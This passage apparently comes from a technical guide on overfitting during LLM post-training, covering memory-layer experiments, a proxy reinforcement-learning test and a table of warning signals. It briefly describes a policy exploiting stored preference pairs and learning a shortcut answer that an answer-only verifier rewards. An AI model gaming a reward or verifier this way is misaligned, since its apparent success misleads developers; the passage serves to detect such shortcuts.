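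They then continued training a model with this memory for five passes over small datasets, as developers often do in post-training. The final gap was 0.92 on programming data and 0.68 on maths data. Freezing the memory reduced the gaps to 0.20 and 0.16 but did not eliminate them, so the rest of the network could also overfit.

Their test for reinforcement learning is only a proxy. They trained the model to predict the fixed text of maths problems and reference answers from an existing reinforcement learning dataset, so the policy generated no responses and received no rewards. The final gap was 0.51, or 0.43 with the memory frozen. This shows that a model can memorize repeated problems and answers, but not that on-policy training causes sudden overfitting. The experiments also measured loss rather than response quality, and Kopiczko and colleagues show that the two can move in opposite directions.

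### Signals for stopping, regenerating and adding prompts

Using a prompt up to 25 times did little harm in one setting, so repetition alone is not a reason to change the data. A developer needs to measure the policy's responses to held-out prompts, and can then compare the results with those on the training data.

| Signal | Probable problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO margins grow while the win rate on held-out prompts falls | The policy is exploiting the stored pairs | Stop and return to the best checkpoint |
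| The policy rarely writes anything like the stored rejected responses | The pairs no longer contain its mistakes | Regenerate and judge responses |
| The pass rate rises on training prompts but not on new ones | The prompts have little left to teach | Add different prompts, or stop |
| Pass@k falls at large *k* while pass@1 stays level | The policy is losing alternative solutions | Stop earlier, or focus on hard prompts |
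| Token accuracy on demonstrations approaches 100% | The model has memorized them | Stop, or add demonstrations |

Regenerating responses doesn't fix overfitting to repeated prompts. Suppose the policy has learned to answer 27 whenever a prompt mentions the baker from one training problem. It could generate a thousand differently worded solutions, and a verifier that checks only the final answer would strengthen this shortcut by rewarding all of them, even if the steps made no sense.

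The developer has to change the question to detect this. If the baker fills four trays instead of three, the answer becomes 39. A policy that has learned to multiply and subtract will solve both versions about equally often. If the policy does much better on the original, it needs new training problems.
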